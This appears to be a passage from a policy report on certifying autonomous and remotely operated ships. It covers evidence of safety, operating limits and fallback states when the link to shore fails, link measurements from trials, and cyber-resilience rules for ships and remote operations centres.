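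RBAT distinguishes active supervision, in which an operator watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which the operator waits for an alert. One operator can actively supervise one ship entering port, but will have difficulty supervising two that arrive at the same time. Any safety measure that relied on continuous attention might no longer count. The owner could stagger the arrivals or redesign the measures to work with passive supervision. Passive supervision may lower the protection rating by one level in many scenarios, because some faults never trigger an alert.

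Massterly's centre in Norway went from one ship to a trial with three in about seven months, so this kind of review could come up often. Changes outside the ship are easier to overlook. If satellite interference begins along an approved route, the owner could argue that the ship, the centre and the concept of operations have not changed. The administration can avoid this argument by writing assumptions about traffic and satellite reception into the approval, so that a change in either triggers a review.

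### Why years without an accident prove little

The simplest evidence of equivalence would be a very long record without accidents. If accidents happen at a constant average rate of *λ* per ship-year, the probability of having none in *n* ship-years is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound on *λ* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λ* = ln 20 ÷ *n*, or about 3/*n*.

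Suppose comparable crewed ships have one serious accident per 100 ship-years. To show with 95% confidence that an automated ship's rate is no higher, 3/*n* must be 0.01 or less, which requires about 300 ship-years without an accident. The four ships in Japan's MEGURI programme would need 75 years to accumulate that many. After three years without an accident, they would have 12 ship-years, enough to rule out only rates above one accident every four ship-years, 25 times the baseline. For total losses, which occur worldwide at a rate of roughly one per 1,700 ship-years, the same test would require about 5,200 ship-years without a loss.

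The test can also reject a fleet that meets the standard. A fleet exactly as safe as the illustrative baseline has only a 5% chance of completing 300 ship-years without an accident. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times safer than the baseline. Allowing one accident makes the test easier for a safer fleet to pass, but raises the requirement to about 474 ship-years.

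The assumption of a constant accident rate also fails for real fleets. A major software update can change the rate, so experience with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Ships that run the same software can share a hidden fault, so adding up their years of operation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An administration therefore can't wait for accident statistics before it approves a ship, and it shouldn't treat a few years without accidents as proof that the approval was right.

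### Near misses, simulation and safety cases

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner, but it is hard to know what they predict. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) found that 82% of the studies it reviewed defined safety by how closely, or how soon, two vessels would pass. A ship can score well on this measure because other vessels keep moving out of its way. Ten near misses might also correspond to one accident on a crewed ship but three on an automated one, and nobody will know the ratio until there have been accidents. Some near misses are never recorded. For example, software that trusted Rosco Poplar's false position would have logged a normal passage.

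Simulation can cover thousands of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage at sea, but it covers only situations its designers thought to include. The IMO annex says that simulation should not replace full-scale testing.

The most flexible alternative is a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) starts from the claim that a system is "acceptably safe", which it defines as meeting all safety-related requirements well enough for the responsible people to sign off. A safety case can combine test results, near misses and risk assessments that would prove little separately. However, its conclusion depends on the quality of the list of requirements, and the organisation that writes the safety case usually wants the ship approved.

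A flag administration can make a safety case harder to manipulate by having an independent reviewer try to refute it. It should also require the submitter to name the comparison ship and the groups at risk before testing starts, and to state which findings in service would end the approval. For example, the submitter might agree to put a watchkeeper back on the bridge if the software fails to detect more than a set number of small boats in its first year.

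## Operating limits, fallback states and loss of the link to shore

A ship's approval applies only under certain conditions, such as moderate waves and a working link to shore. The ship therefore needs defined limits and a safe fallback state for when it can't stay within them. The terms IMO's code uses for these limits and fallback states are easy to confuse because some describe a single system and others the whole ship.

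### From a failed camera to a drifting ship

A hypothetical 90-metre cargo ship sails along a coast with nobody aboard. An autonomous navigation system steers it, and a remote operator supervises over a 5G link, with a satellite link as backup.

| Term | Meaning in the Code | On the invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The range of conditions in which one system works as intended | The camera system needs all four cameras and two nautical miles of visibility |
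| Operational envelope | What the whole ship can do, and its limits | 12 knots with four cameras, 8 knots with three; an operator must be connected |
| Degraded state | One system has left its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | A camera fails and the ship slows to 8 knots |
| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that can't stay within its envelope | The link fails, and the ship goes to a waiting area and stays there |
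| Unsafe state | Outside the envelope but not in a fallback state, or beyond the ship's capabilities in a way that could cause an accident | The engine stops too, and the ship drifts towards the coast |
| Contingency plan | Actions for a ship that has gone beyond its fallback states | The centre warns nearby ships and sends a tug |

The camera fails first, while the ship is in open water. The ship slows down and continues, because its envelope allows it to operate with three cameras. Half an hour later the 5G signal weakens, and the operator's video shrinks to one low-resolution picture. If the envelope allows video of that quality in open water, the ship is still in a degraded state, but it should not enter the narrow channel ahead, where the operator needs to see more. Then both links fail and no operator is connected, so the ship has left its envelope and must enter the fallback state.

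The operational envelope may allow a missing camera or a weak link to shore but not both together, because the operator can then no longer check the side that the camera covered. The Code calls for the envelope to include all reasonably foreseeable degraded states. Ten systems that can each be working or degraded have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody will assess them all. It would be more practical to write the envelope as a list of minimum capabilities, such as two independent ways of detecting a vessel in every direction, and have the ship check which of them it still has.

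The Code uses its terms inconsistently. It defines a degraded state as a deviation from normal operation, but defines normal operation as anything within the envelope, which includes degraded states. Its chapter on system design also uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which would be a degraded state under the chapter on operating limits. This could cause problems in certification, because the record attached to a ship's certificate lists fallback states for the whole ship. If a supplier describes a camera system's backup mode as a fallback, the ship could seem to have an extra fallback state.

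### Limits that other people can break

The envelope covers the operating area, weather, traffic, connectivity, and the division of work between people and software. Suggested limits in the Code's template include a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

A ship can exceed a traffic limit simply because other vessels approach it. *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number*, published by CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for mariners, describes an uncrewed vessel and its support boat leaving a fuelling jetty just as a crowd of sailing vessels entered the harbour. Neither could manoeuvre safely. By then, stopping would not have brought the uncrewed vessel back within a traffic limit. The limit for setting out should therefore be stricter than the limit for carrying on, and should allow for the traffic expected over the next half hour.

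People can also ignore a limit they know about. In SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report*, managers extended an uncrewed survey vessel's mission for commercial reasons, although the marine team had raised concerns about worsening weather. The vessel went beyond its planned limits and capsized in busy waters on the way home. The report is anonymous and undated, so outsiders can't check it. A better sensor would not have prevented the accident it describes. The owner's safety-management system should give someone outside the commercial team the authority to end a voyage, and the ship should log every decision to sail beyond its limits.

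### What the Code asks of the link

The connectivity chapter sets no figures for delay or bandwidth, but it does say how the link should behave when something goes wrong.

The link should keep its full capacity after a single failure. If the invented ship needs 20 megabits per second (Mbps) in the channel, each of its two links must be able to carry 20 Mbps. Links of 15 and 10 Mbps would not be enough if either failed. The Code does not define how far "the system" extends. Two satellite dishes on one provider's network protect against a broken dish but not against a failure of the network. The administration should count the provider's network as part of the system and require a second link that does not depend on it. Further redundancy depends on the risk assessment.

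The owner also has to rank the data in advance, so that the most important data gets through when the link's capacity falls. A sensible order might be commands and alarms first, then position and radar, then video, and routine engine statistics last. The ranking goes into the concept of operations. Link requirements should be set separately for each voyage phase and mode of operation, since an operator steering a ship through a harbour needs more from the link than one supervising software in open water.

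Finally, a person or system must monitor the link against those requirements and act when it falls short, if necessary by putting the ship into a fallback state. The Code does not specify how long the ship may wait before responding. Brief interruptions are common, and a ship that reacted to each one would repeatedly stop without need. If *d* is the distance to the nearest danger ahead, *s* the distance the ship needs to stop and *v* its speed, it can wait at most (*d* − *s*)/*v*. With a danger 1,500 metres ahead and a stopping distance of 700 metres, a ship at 12 knots can wait about 130 seconds. At 8 knots, with a stopping distance of 400 metres, it can wait about 270 seconds.

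A ship can gain time by slowing down as its link to shore weakens, before the link fails. Some remotely driven road vehicles already adjust their speed to network performance, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). The ship should also stay in the fallback state until the link has been steady for several minutes, or an unreliable signal could make it leave and re-enter that state repeatedly.

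The Code says that the ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. If nobody is aboard and the link has failed, the notice reaches no one. The centre therefore has to treat lost contact as a sign that the ship has entered a fallback state, and it needs to know in advance what the ship will do and where it will go. The provision does not mention nearby ships, although they have to avoid the ship.

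### What trials have measured

The best public measurements of a ship's link to shore come from *FjordLink*, for which Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025) put a Starlink satellite dish and two 5G routers on a research vessel in Kiel Fjord, Germany, for four months. They collected over 500,000 measurements at vessel speeds of up to 20 km/h. Upload speed matters most for remote operation because the ship sends video ashore, so they tried to send 50 Mbps, enough for several high-definition cameras.

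| Link | Median round trip, moving | Slowest 1% of round trips, moving | Slowest 1%, in port | Mean upload, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 ms | Over 82 ms | Over 107 ms | 36 Mbps |
| 5G, standalone network | 41 ms | Over 1,376 ms | Over 118 ms | 41 Mbps |
| 5G, built on a 4G network | 38 ms | Over 450 ms | Over 185 ms | 49 Mbps |

The slowest results are more useful for setting limits than the medians, which are almost the same and would lead an owner to choose 5G. As the vessel moved away from the base stations, one 5G network took more than 1.3 seconds for one message in a hundred. Starlink's delays were steadier, but it had less upload capacity and its speed varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 Mbps. A ship that needed 30 Mbps would often not get it from Starlink alone. Denizer and colleagues conclude that Starlink needs software that lowers the video quality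 as capacity falls. The administration should then set a minimum picture quality, because otherwise the owner could meet any capacity requirement by sending blurrier video.

At 12 knots, a cargo ship moves about 8.5 metres during the longest of these delays, 1.376 seconds. That distance could matter beside a quay but hardly in open water. Losing the link altogether is a much bigger problem, and delay figures don't measure how often that happens because they include only the messages that got a reply.

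A trial in the German port of Emden showed that a remote-control link can meet its delay limits and still fail. In *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025) controlled a test vessel fitted with four cameras over two mobile networks. They compared the delays with the limits in a guideline from the classification society Bureau Veritas, which are 1,000 milliseconds for control and 2,500 for video. Requests took about 280 milliseconds on average over one company's 5G network and 625 over another's 4G network, both below the 1,000-millisecond limit. But the 4G network lost between 15% and 24% of the video data, compared with 3% to 5% on 5G. When two workstations ashore used the 4G link at once, the connection failed.

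The signal weakened near cranes and dry docks. The guidelines call for sending the most important messages first, but the test system did not do this yet, so a finished one might perform better. There were only five control trials and a different company ran each network, so the results can't show that 4G is always worse. They are still enough to show that approvals should limit lost data and the length of interruptions as well as average delay.

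Researchers disagree about whether public 5G networks can carry remote control. *Considerations on data capacity in 5G networks for MASS vessel communication* (2025), from SINTEF and the ship-equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime, concludes that they lack the upload capacity because operators have built them mainly for downloads. Kiel's better results came from a vessel that stayed in a fjord beside a city, while the SINTEF paper focuses mainly on ships outside the usual coverage areas. In *Assessing Mobile Network Quality for Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, Kalliovaara, Talmola and colleagues (2025) found strong signals along a route through the Finnish and Swedish archipelago. However, they estimated capacity from signal strength, and warned that upload limits and congestion could still be a problem, especially with several vessels in the same area. An owner should measure the network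 along the actual route, at busy times, with as many ships as the centre will run.

Ships that use satellite links can still lose contact with shore. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage cut off two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. The vessels bobbed in the water until the network came back. A cargo ship that held its last course at 12 knots would have travelled 12 nautical miles unsupervised in an hour. In April 2025, operators had also struggled to control several boats and flying drones at once over Starlink, although the Navy's report also blamed equipment from two other suppliers.

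### Four places where stopping may not be safe

A fallback response should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure or the marine environment, and the fallback state itself should not create an intolerable risk. Stopping and waiting often does not meet these criteria.

A stopped ship is an obstacle in a busy traffic lane. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) similarly points out that a remotely driven car that brakes in its lane after losing its connection may be hit from behind, and that this danger, which the fallback itself causes, has received little attention. Ships have more room and usually more time than cars, but a large ship following behind also needs much longer to stop or turn. Anchoring is no better, since COLREG requires ships to avoid it in traffic separation schemes as far as practicable.

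If the link fails in a traffic lane, the better response is to continue slowly with the traffic and leave the lane at a planned point. A ship can do this only if it can navigate and avoid collisions without the operator. A standard for remote driving, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, similarly requires that a vehicle be able to carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own when the link fails, even if it never normally drives itself. IMO's code doesn't explicitly require this ability of ships, but a flag administration should require it of any remotely steered ship that uses busy lanes.

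The Code says that software or a remote operator should be able to activate the anchoring arrangements during a fallback, but anchoring does not work in deep water because an anchor holds only if the chain is several times longer than the depth. If the chain must be five times the depth, a ship with 250 metres of chain can anchor in up to 50 metres of water. In deeper water, the anchor may not hold or even reach the bottom. In shallower water, it may land on a cable or pipeline. The fallback response therefore has to change with the ship's position, and the software should check the depth with an echo sounder before it drops the anchor.

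An ordinary cargo ship, with one propeller and a rudder, can't hold still in a storm. It needs to keep moving to steer, and if it stops it will probably turn side-on to the waves and roll heavily. Crews usually head nearly into the waves at low speed. The Code requires a stability system that measures the ship's motions, warns when they exceed set limits and suggests a new speed and course. If the link has failed and nobody is aboard, no one can follow that suggestion, so the navigation system must be able to act on it.

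Avoiding a storm altogether is much safer than meeting it. If shelter is ten hours away and the storm will arrive in eight, the ship cannot reach shelter in time, even if the sea is calm now. The survey vessel that capsized was already on its way home. Weather limits should therefore apply to the forecast for the time the ship needs to reach shelter, including at the lower speed of a degraded ship.

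The most difficult case is a ship near people in distress. SOLAS requires a master to help if able. The Code calls for each ship to have a rescue plan, rescue equipment that people can use safely without a crew, and a way for those rescued to talk to the remote operations centre. If the link fails during a rescue, the master ashore can't direct the ship, and survivors on board can't reach the centre or anyone through it.

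A standard response could make things worse, because a ship that leaves for its waiting area abandons the people in the water, and one that uses its propeller to hold position could injure them. A reasonable fallback for this case would keep the ship nearby but clear of them, with its propeller stopped if that is safe, and have it repeat the distress call by marine radio, which does not depend on the centre. If the ship is drifting towards a life raft, moving away matters more than staying close. The Code leaves these choices to the plan for each ship, so the administration should ask what the plan says about a lost link.

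### Why one fallback may not be enough

Depending on the risk assessment, the Code may require more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time during normal operations, because the event that pushes a ship out of its envelope may also disable its first fallback. For example, a power failure could cut the link to shore and stop the engine at the same time.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is unavailable |
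|---|---|---|
| Sail slowly to a waiting area | A reliable position, detection of other ships, engine and steering | After a power failure, or when the position is in doubt |
| Keep the bow close to the waves | Heading, engine and steering | After a power failure, or with too little room ahead |
| Anchor | Shallow water, a suitable seabed and an anchor release that still has power | In deep water, or over cables |

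In deep water, the three fallbacks on the list may amount to only one, because the first two both need the engine. The administration should therefore check the options for each part of the route and identify any single failure that would remove them all.

If no system on a ship would keep working after a power failure, distance from shore can provide some protection. A ship ten nautical miles offshore that drifts toward the coast at two knots takes about five hours to reach it, so the contingency plan works if a tug can arrive sooner. The Code extends the SOLAS emergency towing arrangements to all ships it covers. If there is no other quick way to deploy them, software or a remote operator should be able to deploy them, so that a tug can connect to a ship with nobody aboard.

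Having more fallbacks is not always better, because each one needs testing and software that has to choose between several can choose the wrong one. The certificate record must list the order in which the ship should try them, which at least makes the choice predictable.

A fallback state also has to keep the ship safe for long enough. The Code calls for machinery that can support the fallback states and tolerate a lost link, but it doesn't set a minimum time. The Navy's outage lasted almost an hour, and Iranian media claimed that the tanker VL Prosperity lost communications for 30 hours. An owner should state how long the ship can stay safe without help, taking account of fuel, power and changing weather, and compare this with how long help would take to arrive.

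### Leaving the limits without noticing

A ship can enter a fallback state only if something detects that it has left its limits, which is a weakness of all these measures. The Code says that each autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. Remote operators should also know when conditions on the ship leave the envelope, and both safeguards depend on data from the ship.

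An automated ship that relied on a false position like Rosco Poplar's would be in an unsafe state in the Code's terms, but every screen would show normal operation. Nothing would trigger the first fallback, so having a second or third would not help.

One option is to let the ship carry on only while an independent source keeps confirming its position, rather than until something shows that the position is wrong. In a narrow channel, the ship might need a matching radar fix every minute and slow down if none arrived. The Marco Polo and Rosco Poplar cases support this approach, since radar contradicted the false position in both, but nobody has published a trial of such a rule on a working cargo ship.

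The main drawback of this position check is false alarms. A ship that sails 5,000 hours a year and checks its position every minute makes 300,000 checks. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the ship would enter a fallback state unnecessarily about 30 times a year. Requiring two failed checks in a row would cut this to about once in 330 years if the checks were independent, but they won't be, because rain that spoils one radar fix will probably spoil the next. The first response should therefore be mild, such as slowing down in safe water while the system looks for a third source of position data.

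Another proposal is to have software look for dangers that the ordinary system has missed. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The model either suggests one cautious fallback manoeuvre, with a brief reason, or makes no suggestion. It is meant to cover the time between an alert and a person taking control. Such a model could detect breaking waves ahead even if the chart display showed deep water, but it could not detect a submerged rock or work in fog. The design assumes that a human can override the model immediately, so evidence that it helps a connected operator would not justify letting it act alone once the link has failed.

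*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) argues that many AI systems halt, wait or rigidly follow a fixed procedure when communication fails, just when someone needs to make decisions. It proposes research into AI that could take over temporarily and report how confident it is. Fixed procedures do suit some difficult cases poorly, but the Code calls for fallback responses that are defined in advance and testable, and an adaptable system is harder to test. Confidence reports would help when data is missing or obviously contradictory, but much less when a false position is plausible, because the software would have no sign that it was wrong. For now, the adaptable part of the system should choose only among responses that the administration has already approved.

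The most useful response today is to test for the problem. The Code's verification plan already covers fallback states and incorrect and unexpected inputs. A submitter could test these together in a simulator by gradually shifting the reported position and recording how far the ship strays before it reacts. If the ship strays 350 metres and a channel's margin is 200 metres, the administration can keep the ship out of that channel until the owner improves the checks.

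## Cyber-resilience requirements for ships and remote operations centres

A fallback state protects a ship that has lost its link to shore. It may do nothing against an attacker who has broken into the remote operations centre (ROC), because the link can still work while carrying the attacker's commands. Cyber rules have to cover both this danger and infected chart computers, which are already a problem on ships.

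The rules cover cyber risk management, hardening and recovery. Risk management means working out what could go wrong, who is responsible and what staff must do. Hardening means making equipment difficult to break into. Recovery means returning to safe operation after a successful attack. For example, to deal with viruses on memory sticks, a company can require staff to scan every stick (risk management), block USB ports (hardening) and keep a clean copy of the chart software for the crew to reinstall (recovery).

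The most detailed rules for ships come from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). Its *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), or UR E26, covers the ship as a whole, and a companion requirement, UR E27, covers the individual systems on board. The table shows the purpose of each main rule.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Managing risk | Hardening | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
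| IMO resolution MSC.428(98) | Companies that operate ships | Cyber risk in the safety-management system | – | Left to the company |
| IMO guidelines MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.3 | All of shipping, voluntarily | Main subject | General advice | General advice |
| UR E26 | Most new ships on international voyages | Inventory and security programme | Network zones, malware protection, access control | Response and recovery plans |
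| UR E27 | Systems on those ships | – | Main subject | Backup functions |
| IEC 63154 | Bridge and radio equipment | – | Main subject | – |
| US Coast Guard rule | US-flagged ships; US port and offshore facilities | Cybersecurity officer, assessment and plan | Accounts, devices and networks | Response plan and backups |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Larger transport companies, but not individual ships | Main subject | Measures in proportion to the risk | Backups and crisis management |
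| MASS Code, chapters 12 and 17 | Ships and ROCs under the voluntary Code | Security assessment and plan | Authenticated data, intrusion detection | Steps for a compromised centre |

### Rules for companies

In 2017, the IMO's safety committee affirmed in resolution MSC.428(98) that a company's safety-management system should take account of cyber risk. It encouraged flag states to check this no later than the company's first annual audit after 1 January 2021. The resolution applies widely because almost every company with ships in international trade must already have such a system, whatever the age of its ships.

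The IMO's guidelines on maritime cyber risk management, whose third revision the Maritime Safety Committee approved in May 2024, contain only high-level recommendations and do not specify what a ship's computers must be able to do. For more detail, ABS's *Maritime Cybersecurity* directs owners to flag administrations and industry standards.

An auditor following this approach may see good procedures but miss bad practice. The crew of the ship that reported malware on its way to New York in 2019 knew its network was risky but still used it to update charts. Some classification societies offer closer audits of the company. The Japanese society ClassNK audits management commitment, risk assessment and incident preparedness, according to MarineLink's *ClassNK Releases Second Edition of Cyber Security Management Guidelines* (2026).

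The US Coast Guard's rule, in force since 16 July 2025, is more demanding. Owners of US-flagged ships, and of ports and offshore facilities covered by US maritime security law, must appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems and submit a cybersecurity plan for approval. The rule as published set a July 2027 deadline for the plan.

NIS2 replaced an earlier EU directive in October 2024. It applies to medium-sized and large companies in important sectors, including water transport, but its annex excludes the individual vessels those companies operate. According to the European Commission's *Union submission to the 50th session* (2026), companies must protect their systems against all hazards, including attacks, system failures, human error and natural events.

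NIS2 may be the closest thing to a binding cyber rule for remote operations centres. A centre owned by an EU shipping company is part of the company's network ashore, so the directive probably covers it even though the ship is exempt. But a centre in Singapore that operates a Liberian-flagged ship would probably fall outside both NIS2 and the American rule, unless its owner has a European business that NIS2 covers.

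Under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of digital products will have to meet security requirements and provide security updates. The Act exempts equipment covered by the EU's marine-equipment directive, such as electronic chart displays (ECDIS). The directive may not cover software that steers a ship. In that case, the Act would require security updates for an autonomous navigation system but not for the chart display that supplies it with data.

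### Rules for ships and equipment

IACS withdrew the first version of UR E26 before it took effect. The revised version applies to ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024. It covers passenger ships and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages, along with larger high-speed craft, mobile drilling units and some offshore construction vessels. For older ships it is only guidance. The Japanese and Norwegian cargo ships that now sail with autonomous or remote functions are outside its mandatory scope while they trade domestically, although their owners may follow it voluntarily.

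UR E26 has five functional areas: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Identification starts with an inventory of every relevant computer and its software. The inventory must list software components as well as complete programs, and the owner must keep it up to date for the life of the ship. Listing components could have exposed the obsolete web server that caused 14 of the 15 weaknesses in the Croatian training ship's ECDIS, if someone had also checked when support for each component ended.

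Protection depends heavily on dividing the ship's computers into security zones, which are groups of systems with the same security requirements. A firewall or similar device controls each boundary, and only traffic that the ship's designers have explicitly allowed may cross it. Navigation and communication systems cannot share a zone with machinery or cargo systems. Wireless devices need their own zones, and required safety functions must be physically separate from other zones. A virus on the crew's entertainment network should therefore have no direct route to the engine controls.

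An autonomous navigation system makes zoning harder because it has to send orders to the engine and rudder across a zone boundary. The boundary can block everything except steering and speed orders, but it can't check whether an order to turn to port is sensible. If an attacker controls the navigation system, harmful orders could look like ordinary traffic. The machinery should therefore have its own limits, such as a maximum rudder angle at full speed, that the navigation system cannot change.

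The rules require computers to have anti-malware software if it is available and does not impair their work. Otherwise the owner must rely on procedures, physical safeguards or the manufacturer's recommendations. Visitors who need to print a document should use a computer isolated from the ship's networks, which would address the risk from inspectors' memory sticks that BIMCO describes.

After an incident, the crew needs a response plan, a way to isolate the affected network and local controls that still work. UR E26 also calls for backups and a plan for restoring systems from them. A system disabled by a cyber incident should go into a "minimal risk condition", generally a stable, stopped state. Stopping is reasonable for a cargo pump but not always for a ship's engine. The designer of an automated ship has to check that the ship as a whole remains safe when individual systems go into their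 safe states.

UR E27 requires 30 security functions for every system in scope, including identifying its users, and 11 more for systems that communicate with untrusted networks. Suppliers must also provide instructions for disabling functions the ship doesn't need.

For navigation and radio equipment, a classification society may accept the bridge-network standard IEC 61162-460, or an equivalent, in place of UR E27's security functions, as long as the ship meets UR E26. IEC 63154, published in 2021, provides tests for basic protection in bridge and radio equipment, covering areas such as user accounts, removable devices and software maintenance. An owner buying a "cyber-certified" chart display should therefore ask which standard it passed.

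UR E26 is also limited because its definition of a cyber incident covers offensive acts but explicitly excludes system failures, whereas NIS2 includes both. For a ship with nobody on the bridge, it makes little difference whether an attacker or a bad update has stopped the chart computer, so a flag administration should require the same ability to recover from either.

### A centre outside the ship's defences

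UR E26 applies to ships and treats any network outside its scope as untrusted, including the remote operations centre's network. This is a sound way to protect the ship, because its defences must control traffic from the centre much as they would traffic from the internet. But it does nothing to make the centre itself secure.

The MASS Code covers part of this gap. It calls for a centre's facilities to be protected from unauthorised access, and for the ship's security assessment and plan to take account of the centre. A footnote refers to UR E26 and UR E27 in connection with computers on the ship and ashore. However, IMO has not adapted those requirements to a centre, so the owner and the flag administration have to decide how to apply a rule about shipboard zones to an office.

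IACS does not require every system to identify each user individually, and it allows screens that officers need immediately to work without a login if they are in a room with controlled access. This makes sense on a bridge, where a forgotten password could cause an accident. But at a centre where several shifts control several ships, each operator should have a personal account, so that the centre can cancel a stolen password without locking out everyone else.

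Isolation is also harder on a remotely steered ship. UR E26 requires that a zone can be isolated without affecting the primary functions of the systems in it, but cutting the link to shore disconnects the person steering. Such a ship can use isolation as a defence only if it can reach a fallback state without the operator.

### When an attacker gets into the centre

The MASS Code's requirement for intact, authenticated data should stop an outsider from sending orders to the ship or altering them in transit, but it does not stop someone who has taken over an operator's workstation, because their orders would come from the remote operations centre and pass authentication.

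The Code therefore also requires means of detecting physical intrusion, physical attacks on the ship, and cyber intrusion or interference. For a compromised centre, the ship security plan should provide for these steps:

1. Detect the breach early.
2. Use a separate mechanism to isolate the centre safely and shut down its communications and control.
3. Put the ship into a predefined fallback state, or take control from another location, which may be the ship itself.
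4. Reconnect to the centre only after someone has made it secure and validated this.

The steps are in the right order, but each leaves decisions to the owner. Suppose a centre is controlling three ships at 12 knots when its intrusion alarm sounds. If the staff take half an hour to decide whether the alarm is real, each ship travels six nautical miles under possibly hostile control. If they isolate the centre immediately and the alarm is false, all three ships enter fallback states unnecessarily. A sensible first response would be to have the ships reject changes to their approved routes while someone outside the centre checks the alarm.

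The Code does not specify who can trigger the isolation. The mechanism should not run on the centre's own network, since an attacker there could disable it. It also needs strong protection against misuse, because anyone able to trigger it could disconnect every ship from its operators at once. The owner might authorise a duty officer at another site, who would have a separate communication channel to each ship.

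The Code's chapter on remote operations allows only one location to control a ship at a time, which prevents two operators from giving conflicting orders. A normal transfer can rely on the cooperation of the centre giving up control. If an attacker has taken over that centre, the ship must be able to end the centre's control without its agreement, because the attacker could otherwise keep control by refusing the transfer.

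A backup centre also needs enough staff and enough independence from the main centre. Japan's MEGURI programme already has two shore centres, so a second location is practical. But if both centres use the same passwords and the same supplier's servers, a single attack could disable both. If the backup centre has one operator for three ships, the owner should decide in advance which ship gets help first, probably the one with the least time left in its fallback state.

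Validation before reconnection is the easiest step to rush, because every hour of delay costs money. A centre can look normal after a restart and still contain the malware, and a recent backup may contain it too if the attacker got in before the backup was made. Someone who does not answer to the commercial team should approve the reconnection. The Code requires validation of the centre but does not explicitly require a check of the ships it was connected to. The owner should add this check, since an attacker may have altered a ship's settings before isolation.

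The Code calls for authorised people to be able to access the security plan, so it must not be stored only on the centre's servers, where an attack could make it unavailable. Remote operators should take part in security drills. At least one drill should involve a real disconnection, with a crew aboard the ship as a safeguard, because a tabletop exercise can't test whether the isolation mechanism works.

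### How the rules would have worked in past cases

The published incidents show that the newer rules address real problems but cover few of the ships that have had them.

| Case | Most relevant requirement | Would it have helped? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus on both ECDIS networks of a new bulk carrier | Malware protection and control of removable media | Probably | Nobody established how the virus got aboard |
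| Chart computers that crashed after an update | Software inventory and control of changes | Probably | The crash was not an attack |
| Ship bound for New York, 2019 | Separate networks and malware protection | Probably | The building contract predates UR E26 |
| ShipManager servers, 2023 | Company rules on suppliers and backups | Perhaps | Shipboard rules do not reach a supplier's servers |
| Tanker VL Prosperity, 2026 | Control of connections to shore | Unknown | Investigators have not published the cause |
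| Ferry Marco Polo, 2023 | Software inventory | Perhaps | There was no attack, and the ship was too old |

UR E26 could have stopped the bulk carrier's virus before delivery. It requires the systems integrator, usually the shipyard, to keep malware protection current during construction and demonstrate that it works before handing over the ship. If the virus still got in, the zoning rules might not have kept it off the second ECDIS, because one zone can contain several systems. Owners who rely on two ECDIS units to back each other up should put them in separate zones.

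The crashed chart computers show why a thorough inventory is useful, because a technician could have used one to check the update against their operating systems beforehand. An inventory might also have shown that Marco Polo's satellite receiver needed new software, but only if the manufacturer had published a warning.

A ship's nationality can matter as much as its age. The US Coast Guard's new cyber rule did not apply to VL Prosperity because the tanker flew a foreign flag, although American officers could still board it. Foreign ships carry much of the trade through American ports, so the rule can make a port's computers more secure without making the ships docked there more secure.

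Most ships will be outside UR E26 well into the 2030s because the rule covers only newer ships. If ships take two years to build and last for 25, owners replace 4% of the fleet each year. Ships covered by the rule would then make up about 2% of the fleet in December 2026, 22% in January 2032, when the binding MASS Code is due, and half in about 2039. The actual figures depend on how many ships owners order and scrap.

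Since June 2025, ABS has offered an optional notation for existing ships, based on UR E26. This option matters for automation because the MASS Code has no cut-off date for construction. An owner could convert a ship built in 2015 to remote operation, and IACS would not require it to meet UR E26.

The flag administration should make the relevant parts of UR E26 a condition of any such conversion. This may be expensive, because dividing an old ship's networks may require new cables and computers. An owner could reduce the cost by putting the new remote-control equipment in its own zone and not connecting it to systems it doesn't use. If the ship can't be made secure even in this way, it is a poor candidate for remote operation.

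### Why secure equipment still accepts false signals

A satellite receiver with every security function in UR E27 could still calculate a false position from counterfeit signals, and the ship could then follow it. Hardening restricts who can log in, which programs can run and what traffic can cross a network, but the receiver still has to accept radio signals from its antenna. Most civil satellite signals contain nothing that proves their origin.

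Europe's Galileo satellites now transmit extra data that lets a suitable receiver authenticate their navigation messages. This makes simple counterfeit signals easier to reject. It offers less protection against genuine signals that someone records and rebroadcasts with a delay, and none against jamming.

It is also unclear whether UR E26 covers this kind of interference. Its scope is limited to offensive acts that target systems on ships, while its definition of a cyber incident also includes acts that only affect them. Jamming aimed at drones around the Strait of Hormuz, for example, might fit the definition but not the scope. The flag administration can avoid this question by treating the comparison of satellite positions with radar as a navigation requirement that applies whatever causes the error.

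### Surveys, updates and AI-assisted attacks

UR E26 requires more practical tests when a ship enters service than at any later survey. These include overloading the networks and checking anti-malware software with a harmless test file. The owner must show records that the security programme is working at the first annual survey, but at later annual surveys only if the classification society asks. Many of the practical tests are repeated only at the special survey, normally every five years, and the overload tests are repeated then only if the systems have changed.

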